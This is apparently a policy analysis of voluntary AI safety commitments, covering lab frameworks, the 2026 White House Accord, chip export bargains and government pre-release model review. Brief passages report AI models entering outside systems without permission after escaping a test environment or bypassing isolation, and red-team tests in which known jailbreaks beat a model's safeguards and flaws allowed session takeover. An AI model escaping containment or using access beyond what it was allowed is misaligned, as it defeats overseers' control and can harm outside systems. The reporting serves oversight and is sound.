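The deadline seems to have had an effect. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks before the Seoul summit. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, written at the Paris summit, lists first frameworks from Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and G42, and an update from Google DeepMind. Companies may have wanted publicity at the summit, but it is hard to see why so many would have published at about the same time without the deadline. This timing is better evidence that a pledge changed behaviour than a high disclosure score is, though it shows only that companies published documents.

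Other companies, including Mistral and Zhipu, missed the date. xAI met it only with a draft, in which it promised a revised version within three months, but the revision took six. In July 2025, while the final version was overdue, xAI released its Grok 4 model without a safety report. None of these companies faced a penalty.

The frameworks were also hard to compare. Most described their thresholds in words, such as whether a model gave a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. xAI's finished framework of August 2025 included some numbers. Among other conditions for release, a model had to give dishonest answers in fewer than half the cases on a published test called MASK. Outsiders can easily check a threshold like this, but a model could pass while answering dishonestly almost half the time.

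### Escape clauses and rewrites

Several labs wrote exceptions into their frameworks in case their rivals were less careful. Anthropic's October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to reach the same dangerous capability without equivalent protection. Anthropic reasoned that it would then add little to the total risk. Under Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework, whether the company used its own measures depended partly on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

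OpenAI added such a clause when it rewrote its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The clause let OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, and would have to announce the adjustment publicly. Meta's framework of February 2025 had a similar effect because of how it defined critical risk. A model fell into that category only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack, so a rival's model that already made the attack possible could take Meta's out of the category.

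These clauses do not necessarily show bad faith. In the race that Han and colleagues modelled, a developer that stayed safe against an unsafe rival earned almost nothing, and promises took effect only if both developers made them.

The labs' version is weaker because each lab judges whether its rivals have been careless, and one careless developer can release all the others from their promises. The reasoning about small additions to risk also fails when several labs use it. Suppose one company's unprotected model creates a 2 in 1,000 chance of a disaster each year, and four other labs each calculate that dropping their safeguards would add only 0.5 in 1,000. Each addition is small compared with the existing risk, but the four together double it to 4 in 1,000.

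Anthropic went further in February 2026. The third version of its policy dropped the company's promise to hold back a model until adequate safeguards were ready. It separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and moved some of the most demanding measures into the second group. Anthropic also promised to publish regular risk reports, which could make its conduct easier to follow. But it had abandoned the hardest part of its promise while competition was making that part even harder to keep.

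Labs have good reasons to revise their frameworks, and some revisions made the frameworks stricter. In September 2025, for example, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the risks it tracks. But a lab can tighten or remove a safeguard without anyone else's agreement. The three tests therefore give a mixed result for the Seoul promise. Outsiders could easily see whether a company had published a framework, but a company lost little by being late and could rewrite the contents on its own. Laws in California and the European Union now attach legal consequences to some of these documents.

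### Who wrote the Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 came largely from the industry. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, began thinking about it at a state dinner the week before. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, adds that he was sitting beside House Speaker Mike Johnson. Zuckerberg then talked to Nvidia's Jensen Huang and circulated a draft. Huang gathered support and, by some accounts, helped shape the text along with administration officials.

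The government set the goals in the Dutch covenants, whereas one of the companies that would have to keep the Accord's promises drafted them. This probably explains why the companies agreed so quickly and why the Accord required so little of them.

The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch where the others agreed to the terms. A law would have applied to both companies without their consent. Both had signed the White House pledge of 2023 and the Seoul commitments, and both scored above average on the White House pledge.

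### The Accord clause by clause

Under the first clause, companies should have internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend) during both training and deployment. These controls should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks. Because the clause includes training, it applies to models that a company hasn't released, unlike a promise about releases.

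Companies should also ensure that their models do not hack or enter other systems in unintended ways. Mascellino connects this wording to four recent cases, reported by Anthropic, in which its Claude models entered outside systems without permission after reaching the internet from a test environment, and to similar failures disclosed by OpenAI and Meta. According to *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026), the top labs already have such controls. But OpenAI disclosed that the model behind a breach of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, had bypassed a mechanism meant to isolate it from the web. Because controls can fail in this way, a promise that someone will check whether they work is worth much more than a promise to have them.

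Under the next two clauses, an internal team should confirm that the controls operate as intended and that the company fixes any faults, and an independent external "auditor or evaluator" should then assess whether the controls work. A company can choose either, though the two jobs can be quite different. An auditor might confirm that a lab followed its own procedure, while an evaluator might attack the model and find that the procedure does not work. Auditors could start from a standard for AI safety audits that a startup called AIUC published in 2025, but Deutscher does not indicate that the signatories must use it.

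Under the fourth clause, an independent board committee would receive reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of checkers. This may be the most powerful of the four steps, because a board can overrule a chief executive who wants to release a model. Its value will vary by company. At Meta, for example, Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes and can replace directors, so the committee would not be fully independent of him.

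Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies were already taking some of the Accord's steps in some form, or had promised them before. OpenAI, for example, had set up a board committee on safety in 2024. The Accord is not a commitment to those steps in Sánchez-Cuenca's sense, because the companies had no temptation to do otherwise. It may still matter for a company that had fewer checks in place, or that later wants to drop one.

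The Accord is narrower than the earlier pledges in some ways. None of the four steps, as Mascellino describes them, requires a company to publish its results, protect its model weights from theft or hold back a model that crosses a threshold. Faults should be "remediated", but a lab could release a model before fixing them.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and said it "may make sense to codify these steps" in law over time. They did not specify when or under what condition that should happen, or who would decide, but they committed to the four steps whether or not a law followed.

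### The December deadlines

At first the Accord had no dates and nobody to run it. On 4 October Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, according to Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*. The six companies met the task force and agreed on deadlines, which the White House published on 3 December. Stan lists them:

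| Clause | Deadline | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 | The roadmap, but probably not the standards |
| Internal team | Form it by 31 December | Whether the company reports having one |
| External auditor | Hire one by 31 December | The auditor's name, if the company gives it |
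| Board committee | "Aim" to hold a meeting by 31 January | Very little, unless the company describes the meeting |

These dates are a real improvement because they make it clear when a company has missed a step. Within ten weeks, the companies had moved from a page of general principles to dated steps. The public should know by February whether each company has at least announced a roadmap, a much quicker check than the European carmakers faced.

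Oddly, however, the deadline for hiring an auditor is a month before the deadline for having the standards that the auditor will check. Companies will also write those standards themselves, so a company with lax standards could pass its audit more easily than one with strict standards. There is still no deadline for finishing an audit.

### The Accord and the three tests

The December dates help with the first test, whether others can see a breach. If a company has no auditor on 1 January, journalists can ask why. But they may never learn that the company asked its auditor only a narrow question or ignored the answer. The Accord would be much easier to check if each company had to publish its auditor's terms of reference and a summary of the findings.

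The Accord is weaker on the second test, which is what a company would lose by breaking its promise. It sets no penalties, and Trump called it "morally binding". A company that missed a deadline that its five rivals met would look bad, which could matter to business customers. It might also annoy officials who decide on other things it wants, although nobody has tied those decisions to the Accord. The trade commission polices deceptive claims by businesses, so its chairman's role in the task force may discourage a company from announcing an audit that never took place, but any penalty would be for the false claim rather than for skipping the audit.

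The third test is who can change the terms. The companies agreed the deadlines jointly with the task force, so it would be awkward for one of them to move a date alone. But each company controls the parts that determine how demanding the Accord is, including its own standards, its choice of auditor and its response to the findings. If the regular meetings produce common standards, a lab would find it harder to weaken its own quietly. The six companies could also use those meetings to agree on standards that suit the least careful of them.

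### Two readings of the Accord

Supporters can see the Accord as the first step towards something stronger. Zuckerberg told reporters that "this is a start" and that it would not be the only thing the companies ever did. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was more guarded, saying that the mechanism for dealing with AI's risks was "still under discussion". OpenAI had already treated voluntary promises as a step towards law in June 2026, when its *A blueprint for a federal framework* counted the White House commitments among the existing building blocks of a federal safety system. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor whom Rugaber and colleagues quote, thought the Accord was intended to balance regulation with room to innovate, including in safety.

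On the other reading, the Accord settles that the companies are responsible for safety. The signatories wrote that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Trump praised their "tremendous self-policing" and promised the same day never to stifle the technology's growth. The vice president welcomed the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

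The theory of legislative threats favours the second reading. If a government announces that it doesn't want a law, companies have little to avoid by making a pledge, so one would expect the pledge to be modest.

Public pressure may have partly replaced the missing threat. Rugaber and colleagues reported that the White House meeting was meant to address Americans' fears about AI. Two weeks later, *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) covered the Accord alongside the launch of Team Human, a movement that demands an international agreement to slow AI development. The Accord may be an attempt to head off such campaigns, as Lyon and Maxwell's model would suggest. It is doubtful that the Accord is enough, as some experts dismissed it immediately. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce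 the risks.

The 2023 pledge also counts against seeing the Accord as a first step. The companies agreed to follow the pledge until regulation arrived, and three years later Congress had still passed no comprehensive law. But the December deadlines show that the Accord can become more exact without such a law. If a company has no auditor by 31 December and the task force simply gives it another month, the other five will learn that the dates are negotiable too.

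## The chip export licence bargains

The Accord is barely two months old, too recent to show how the government behaves once a bargain is in force. The government's chip export deals have run for longer. From April 2025 to January 2026, American officials changed the terms for Nvidia's AI chip sales to China five times.

These deals are mainly evidence about whether the government keeps its promises. They can also show what a company does when it expects officials to break their terms. They are only indirect evidence about whether a lab would test its models more carefully under a deal, because Nvidia and AMD make their money from chips, not frontier models, and the government asked them for money and some control over who got the chips. However, a lab in Tern's position, with a data centre abroad to fill with chips, would be bargaining with the same agency.

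### Designing chips to the limit

In October 2022 BIS restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips to China. It defined these chips by performance, so a company could design one that fell below the limits. Nvidia slowed the links that connect its A100 to other chips and sold the result in China as the A800.

A year later BIS closed that gap with a new measure called total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia then designed the H20. At 16 bits it manages about 148 trillion operations a second, so its score is

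148 × 16 = 2,368

which is just under one of the rule's thresholds, 2,400. The H100, which Nvidia was selling elsewhere, scores nearly 16,000. But the H20 has faster memory than the H100, which matters a great deal for running a finished model, so officials had a real reason to look at it again.

General rules were unstable too, since they allowed A800 exports for only a year. But BIS changed the rule for every exporter at once and published the new limits, so Nvidia could design another chip to fit them. Nvidia did not have that option when officials restricted the H20.

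### The H20 stop and its reversal

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to export its H20 chip to China. Nvidia had already sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter. The new requirement stopped it from shipping another $2.5 billion of them, and it took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and orders it had placed with suppliers.

According to VectorShift's record of the company's earnings call, Nvidia complained that it had sold the H20 with the previous administration's approval, and that the new control came without a grace period to sell its existing stock. It also told investors that the chip had no market outside China. This was slightly overstated, because Nvidia later sold about $650 million worth to a customer elsewhere, but most of the stock was useless without the government's consent.

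A company in that position is exposed to hold-up, whatever the officials intended. They gave a security reason for the stop, saying the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. They reversed it three months later, in July, when Nvidia announced that the government had assured it of licences. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked the change to a trade agreement under which China would resume exports of rare-earth magnets.

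Neither the chip nor Nvidia's conduct had changed between April and July. In Tern's terms, Nvidia lost the licence and then regained it, both times for unrelated reasons. A company that sees this has little reason to think its own good behaviour will decide what happens next.

### Fifteen per cent

The US government granted the licences in August 2025 in return for a share of revenue. President Trump told reporters that he had asked for 20 per cent of Nvidia's revenue from the chips, and that the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had negotiated him down to 15 per cent. AMD accepted the same share for a similar chip, the MI308.

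Late that month Nvidia estimated that it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s that quarter if "geopolitical" issues were resolved. At those volumes, the five percentage points were worth $100 million to $250 million. Nvidia could have paid far more, since it had already written off the stock and almost any sale was better than none. Officials therefore took much less than their bargaining position allowed, perhaps because a president who wants to announce a deal also has something to lose if the talks fail.

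The terms remained vague after the announcement. In late August Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that the government had not published a regulation codifying the payment (Fortune, 2025). Nvidia left the H20 out of its forecast. Beijing was meanwhile discouraging Chinese companies from buying the chip, and Nvidia earned only about $60 million under the August licences. Fifteen per cent of that is $9 million, compared with the $4.5 billion that the April stop had cost the company.

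Trump defended the sales by calling the H20 obsolete. Lutnick argued that selling China lesser chips would keep its developers dependent on American technology, and David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, warned that a ban would hand the Chinese market to Huawei. These are serious arguments for letting Nvidia sell, but they do not explain the payment. The 15 per cent charge did not reduce any danger the H20 posed, and if the chip posed none, Nvidia should not have needed a licence.

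Trump defended the payment by arguing that the country should share in profits that existed only because he had allowed the sales. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the deal a "beta test" and suggested extending it to other industries. Chatham House feared that other industries would face similar deals, and called this one a dangerous precedent.

A revenue share gives the government its own reason not to revoke the licence, since it earns money for as long as the licence lasts. This makes its promise to Nvidia somewhat more credible. But it also weakens the government's threat to revoke the licence if Nvidia breaches the security conditions, which makes Nvidia's promise to comply less credible.

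### The H200 and the January rule

On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, and that the government would take 25 per cent. On BIS's measure, the H200 scores nearly seven times as high as the H20, which the government had blocked eight months earlier.

BIS wrote the new policy into a rule in January 2026. It had previously presumed that it would refuse such chips, and now it would consider each application on its merits if the chip scored below 21,000 and its memory speed was under 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 meets both limits comfortably. The exporter also had to satisfy a series of conditions, some much easier to check than others:

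| Condition | How easily BIS could check it |
|---|---|
| An independent laboratory in the United States tests the chips | Easily, from the laboratory's report |
| China gets no more than half the processing power that American customers get from the same product | Fairly easily, from sales records |
| The sales do not delay American orders or use up factory capacity needed for them | With difficulty, because BIS has to guess what the factory would otherwise have made |
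| The buyer screens its own customers and keeps military users out | Hardly at all, because the buyer and its data centres are in China |

The rule improved on the August deal because any chipmaker could read it, and a rival with a similar product could apply on the same terms. But "case by case" review still left each decision to officials, and the most important condition for security was the hardest for them to check.

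Enforcement may have been weak even where compliance could be checked. In CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*, some former Commerce Department officials described "chaos" under Lutnick and alleged that the department had failed to act on evidence of chip smuggling. Former employees may hold grudges, but if they are right, an exporter or buyer that broke the licence conditions ran little risk of punishment, whatever the stated penalties.

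### What BIS approved

Licence decisions are normally confidential, so outsiders can rarely compare what companies asked for with what they got. On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power under export control law to publish BIS's records on AI chips for China. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million chips and BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026).

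The exact total was 879,868 chips, about a quarter of the number requested. J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026) adds that the approvals covered 21 applications and that BIS drew up the summary on 11 May 2026.

A quarter could mean that BIS was strict, that exporters had asked for more than they expected to get, as Trump had with his 20 per cent, or that BIS had not finished. The totals alone don't show which explanation is right.

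The choice of buyers drew more criticism. BIS approved 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, together about a quarter of the total. Both companies are on the Defense Department's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, as are two other approved buyers, Baidu and BYD. But Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) points out that BIS cleared the licences for some of the buyers before the Defense Department listed those buyers, so BIS did not ignore the list in those cases. The later listing left the exporter with a valid licence that was suddenly much harder to defend.

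The committee also accused Nvidia of asking to rely on "possible chip-smuggling fronts" in some of its sales. The phrase is the committee's, and a request to use an intermediary does not prove that BIS agreed or that anyone smuggled chips.

Five months after Trump's announcement, BIS had approved the export of almost 880,000 chips but had recorded no deliveries. EconoTimes (2026), in *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips*, reported that BIS had marked the approved licences "Approved, not shipped".

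### Who was deciding

The day the committee released the records, news also spread of how BIS had handled some of the licences. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed staff in recent months to approve H200 sales faster. Two of them said Kessler sometimes told staff to approve exports over other departments' objections (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*).

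The report's sources are anonymous, and an agency head may legitimately overrule a cautious colleague. But if the report is right, the review by several departments gave less protection than it appeared to. The published records also stop in May, so they may miss much of the period when Kessler was pressing for speed.

*Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026) reports, citing sources, that Trump had approved new curbs on these sales three times while Commerce Secretary Lutnick stalled them. So in the autumn of 2026 the president had agreed to tighten Nvidia's terms, but Lutnick was delaying that decision and the BIS chief had been hurrying licences through.

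The models of commitment treat the government as a single player that weighs what it would gain by breaking its word against what it would lose. In the chip export bargains, the terms depended on which official had prevailed most recently. A company can hardly predict such terms from the government's interests, so it has good reason to win over individual officials.

### What reached China

In July 2026 Kessler told the House committee that exporters had made "very few shipments" under the H200 licences and called the quantity "trivial" (quoted in Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Sales then picked up. In the quarter that ended on 25 October, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-family chips to China, according to a Reuters report in Ya Libnan, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). That was about 2 per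 cent of Nvidia's announced revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter.

By then the main obstacle was China, which wants to rely less on American technology and had restricted H200 imports. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 chips each, while around 600,000 were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland. Nvidia had probably not yet recorded most of those as sales, since $2.4 billion for 600,000 chips would be $4,000 each, a small fraction of an H200's price.

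On 17 November Kress, by now also interim chief executive, told investors that Nvidia was no longer shipping the licensed chips to China. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. The forecast in the company's filing that day fits her statement, as it assumed no revenue from data-centre computing chips in China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). But the forecast proves little on its own, because Nvidia had assumed the same in August and then sold $2.4 billion worth of those chips there.

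An American licence is therefore worth only as much as the Chinese government allows. This also weakens the exporter's promise, because the threat of losing a licence matters little once a foreign government has made it almost worthless.

### Whether the payments are legal

The US Constitution provides that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State". The Supreme Court has applied this strictly. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), it struck down a harbour charge on exports because the charge was a percentage of the cargo's value, which bore no fair relation to what exporters cost the harbours. The 15 per cent share of H20 revenue is also based on the value of the goods rather than on what their export costs the government.

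The government could argue that Nvidia had agreed to pay, which made the payment a term of a bargain and not a tax. This is weak, because Nvidia could not get a licence without agreeing. On the clause's wording, a much better answer is that the chips never left "any State". A Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes them for Nvidia, and chips shipped straight from Taiwan to China do not pass through the United States.

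It does not help with the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which bans fees in connection with the submission, processing or consideration of a licence application. The ban applies wherever the chips were made. If BIS would not have granted the licence without the promise of money, it is hard to separate the 15 per cent payment from the application, though officials might argue that it falls only on later sales. The White House seemed unsure too, as its press secretary said in August 2025 that the Commerce Department was still working out the legality.

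The H200 payment is structured differently, apparently to avoid both problems. The January rule requires a laboratory in the United States to test the chips, so they have to enter the country on their way from Taiwan to China. When they arrive, Customs, rather than BIS, collects a 25 per cent import tariff from the importer under a 1962 law that lets the president restrict imports for national security reasons.

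This is neater, but it creates a new difficulty, because a court that looked at the effect of the tariff instead of its name might well call it a tax on exports. The tariff exempts chips for American data centres and for most other domestic uses, so it falls largely on chips that are about to leave the country again. The chips also now pass through the United States, so it is harder for the government to argue that they were never exported from a state.

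The courts may never decide the question. To sue in federal court, a party must show that the payment injured it. Nvidia and AMD could show this, but they would be suing the government that decides whether they get their next licence. Ordinary taxpayers and individual members of Congress usually have no standing, and the 2018 Act exempts BIS's decisions from most of the usual rules for judicial review. The most likely challenger would be a chipmaker that had refused to pay and lost its licence, or one that had given up on the Chinese market and wanted its money back.

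The deal's doubtful legality makes it less secure for both sides. Nvidia could not be confident of enforcing a bargain against the government in court when its central term might be unlawful. The government could have to repay what it collected, as it did with the harbour charge.

### The Gulf approvals

The United States made a different kind of bargain with the United Arab Emirates. In January 2025, the Biden administration published a general rule that would have capped chip exports to most countries, including the Emirates. The Trump administration dropped the rule on 13 May, two days before companies had to comply. Trump announced an AI partnership in Abu Dhabi that same week, so a deal with one country took the place of the general rule.

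Under the partnership, the Emirati company G42 would build a vast data-centre campus, and American companies would operate much of its capacity. The Emirates promised to invest in American data centres at least as large and powerful as their own, and to align their security rules with American ones so that chips would not be diverted to third countries. Reuters reported a preliminary plan to let the Emirates import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42.

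For almost five months the Emirates received little under the plan. Lutnick wanted firm investments first, and the delay frustrated Huang and some American officials. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that BIS had issued the first licences after the Emirates made concrete plans to match them with investment in the United States. The licences were for projects run by American companies. In November the Commerce Department let G42 buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, about a third of the 100,000 a year in the preliminary plan, on condition that it met security and reporting requirements. The department let Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, buy the same number.

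This sequence was slower than either side had advertised, but it was sensible because each side delivered a part and then waited for the other. The United States could withhold the next batch of chips if the Emirates failed to invest, and the Emirates could keep the rest of their money if the chips stopped, so neither had much to gain from cheating at any one step. Nvidia had no such protection in April 2025, because it had built up billions of dollars of inventory before it learned that it would need a licence.

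The instalments protect the Emirates less as time goes on, because a finished campus designed around American chips is hard to use without them.

It is also unclear how much investment the Emirati promise added. Two months before the partnership, the Emirates had pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. If they count the same data centres towards both promises, the United States gained no new investment by licensing the chips. The security conditions are a more certain gain, since nothing suggests that G42 would have accepted American reporting requirements without the licences. However, these conditions cover theft and diversion, not how anyone tests AI models.

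### What the companies learned

Nvidia's forecasts are the best evidence of how far it trusted the terms, because a company can get into serious trouble for misleading its investors. In August 2025, just after winning the licences, it left the H20 out of its forecast. In August 2026, with 879,868 chips approved for it and AMD, Nvidia still assumed no data-centre computing revenue from China, and it did so again in November.

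Distrust of Washington is only part of the reason, since Beijing was blocking the imports by 2026. The August 2025 forecast is hard to interpret for the same reason. But the forecasts do show that a licence under these conditions gives a company very little to plan around.

Nvidia's board also set up a national security committee, as Stanciuc noted. Its chair, Harvey Jones, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace" (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*, 2026). The committee might make the company more careful about where its chips go, or simply better at dealing with officials.

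A less welcome lesson is that companies can gain by holding out. In April 2025 Nvidia could not sell a weak chip to China. By December, after months of lobbying by Huang, it had permission to sell a far stronger one if it gave the US government a quarter of the proceeds. An executive who saw this would reasonably treat a new restriction as an opening offer. If labs reached the same conclusion about safety terms, they would treat a demand for thirty days of outside testing as the start of a negotiation, and the labs that complied at once would feel foolish.

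The move from the H20 to the H200 reduced what Nvidia had at risk. Nvidia designed the H20 to meet US export limits and sell in China, so it had almost no other buyers for that chip. Customers all over the world use the H200, so if Nvidia can't sell its stock in China, it can try to sell it elsewhere. An AI lab might similarly reduce its risk by hiring a security team, which is useful under any rules, before building a facility to one agency's specifications.

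### Congress and the AI OVERWATCH Act

Some members of Congress want to limit this discretion. The AI OVERWATCH Act, which Mast introduced in the House in December 2025, would treat advanced chips somewhat like weapons. Before BIS could license their sale to China or another country of concern, it would have to notify Congress, which would have 30 days to pass a resolution blocking the sale. Mast's committee approved the bill 42 to 2 in January 2026.

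In July Senator Jim Banks got the act into the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). This gave the act a faster route, because Congress passes a defence bill every year and often includes measures that might never get a vote of their own. By mid-October the full House had passed its version and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved the Senate's (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026). For the act to become law, the Senate still had to pass its bill, and negotiators from the two chambers then had to keep the act in the final text.

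Even if the bill passes, Congress will seldom block a sale, because the president can veto a resolution and overriding him takes two-thirds of both chambers. Congress has had a similar power over arms sales for decades and has never stopped one this way. In 2019 it passed resolutions against sales to Saudi Arabia and the Emirates, but Trump vetoed them and the sales went ahead.

The notice itself might matter more. Outsiders only learned which Chinese companies BIS had approved because Mast published the records, six months after BIS compiled them. Under the act, members of Congress would know about a sale before it happened, and an official who wanted to overrule other departments would have to expect questions within weeks.

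The act would do much less for the exporter. In telephone regulation, Levy and Spiller looked for restraints that protected companies from officials changing the terms after the companies had invested. The act's restraint applies when officials loosen the terms, so they could still stop a shipment by letter, without a grace period, as they did in April 2025.

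## Government review of AI models before release

On 12 June 2026, BIS used the export powers it applies to chips to restrict two finished AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It had never before used these powers to control access to an AI model. Their developer, Anthropic, had ninety minutes to comply and suspended access to both models worldwide, according to *Complaint* (2026), filed by the non-profit Protect Democracy in a lawsuit to obtain the government's review rules. Ten days before BIS acted, President Trump had signed an executive order that made government review of new models voluntary.

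In a voluntary review, a lab promises to let officials examine a model and perhaps to delay selling it. The government promises, or seems to promise, to finish quickly and then leave the lab alone.

### From testing agreements to an executive order

In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, access to major new models before and after release. Under these first deals, the institute could only test the models and suggest improvements.

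One early test shows that a bad result could have few consequences. In the autumn of 2024, the institute and its British counterpart examined an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. Most of the publicly known tricks that the American testers tried got past the model's safeguards. The testers pointed out that other companies' models had similar weaknesses. They published their findings about a month after the model went on sale, and Anthropic kept selling it.

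A later test had more effect. In 2025 CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on the web for its user. An attacker could have combined them to take over a user's session, in an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. But CAISI found them after the launch, and OpenAI had a strong incentive to fix flaws that criminals could use against its customers. Neither test shows what a lab would do if the only remedy were an expensive delay.

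In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also signed testing agreements with CAISI. By then the administration wanted more than these agreements provided. Anthropic had announced in April that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking, and officials were drafting an order to give the government early access to such models. A May draft would have allowed the government up to 90 days with a model, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order Trump signed set the limit at 30 days.

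### What the order authorises

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gives the main job to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). They had 60 days to create a classified test of how well models can hack and to design a voluntary framework for reviewing the models that do best on it. The order calls these "covered frontier models".

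| Stage | What the order provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Submission | A developer may ask whether its model is covered | What happens if it doesn't ask |
| Designation | The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials | The threshold, which is classified |
| Government access | Up to 30 days, with protection for the developer's secrets | Who runs the tests and what counts as a bad result |
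| Early access for trusted partners | The developer and the government choose the partners together | The criteria and how long this stage lasts |
| Public release | No new power to require a licence | Whether officials will use powers they already have |

The 30-day limit covers only the time officials have a model before the developer shares it with other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The order does not limit how long those partners can have the model before its public release. If Tern, the hypothetical lab, gave officials the full 30 days and the partners another 60, its customers would wait three months without anyone breaking the limit.

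The review is also narrow because its test measures only cyber capabilities. A model that was mediocre at hacking but unusually helpful to someone making a biological weapon would not be covered.

It is unclear who would review the models. The order requires the three lead agencies to consult the Commerce Department through the standards institute that houses CAISI, but it does not mention CAISI itself, which has the testing agreements. CISA has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials under this administration, according to the Brennan Center, a legal think tank. An understaffed agency might well take all of its 30 days and still test a model only superficially.

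The order states that nothing in its section on model releases authorises a mandatory licence or preclearance. This offers limited protection, because a later clause leaves every agency's existing legal authority intact, including BIS's power over exports. Another clause prevents anyone from enforcing the order in court, so if officials kept Tern's model for 45 days, Tern could not sue them for breaking the order.

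### What happened to Claude and GPT-5.6

The directive to Anthropic was closer to a recall than a review, because it took the models away from existing users. BIS first let only government-approved "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, then lifted its controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after the directive.

OpenAI's case is closer to what the order describes. The company had planned to launch GPT-5.6 openly on 26 June, but it first showed officials its plans and what the model could do. At their request, it then launched only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced this as "bad news", according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch, although the White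 House denied approving it.

Government review therefore changed at least one release and delayed it by at least 12 days. Because OpenAI had announced that it wanted to do something else, this is better evidence that a deal can alter what a lab does than the scores on the White House pledge are. It is much weaker evidence that the lab became more careful, since OpenAI limited who could use GPT-5.6, which is not the same as making the model safer. The partners may have used the time to fix their own software with the model's help, which was one of the order's aims, but there is no public measure of that benefit.

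Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) argues that the government has disclosed almost nothing about how it makes these decisions or who makes them. The government has not named the trusted partners or explained how it chose them. Outsiders can't tell whether the testers found a problem with GPT-5.6, whether OpenAI fixed it, or whether officials just needed more time to review the model.

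Both cases also predate the framework, so they show how officials behaved while improvising. A settled procedure might be quicker or more lenient, or it might be stricter now that officials know the labs will comply.

### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished the framework on time, around 1 August. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, according to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). On 4 August White House staff went over the final version with invited companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that officials had no plans to publish it and that only participating companies would get the details. One official said the framework was unclassified, but that this did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

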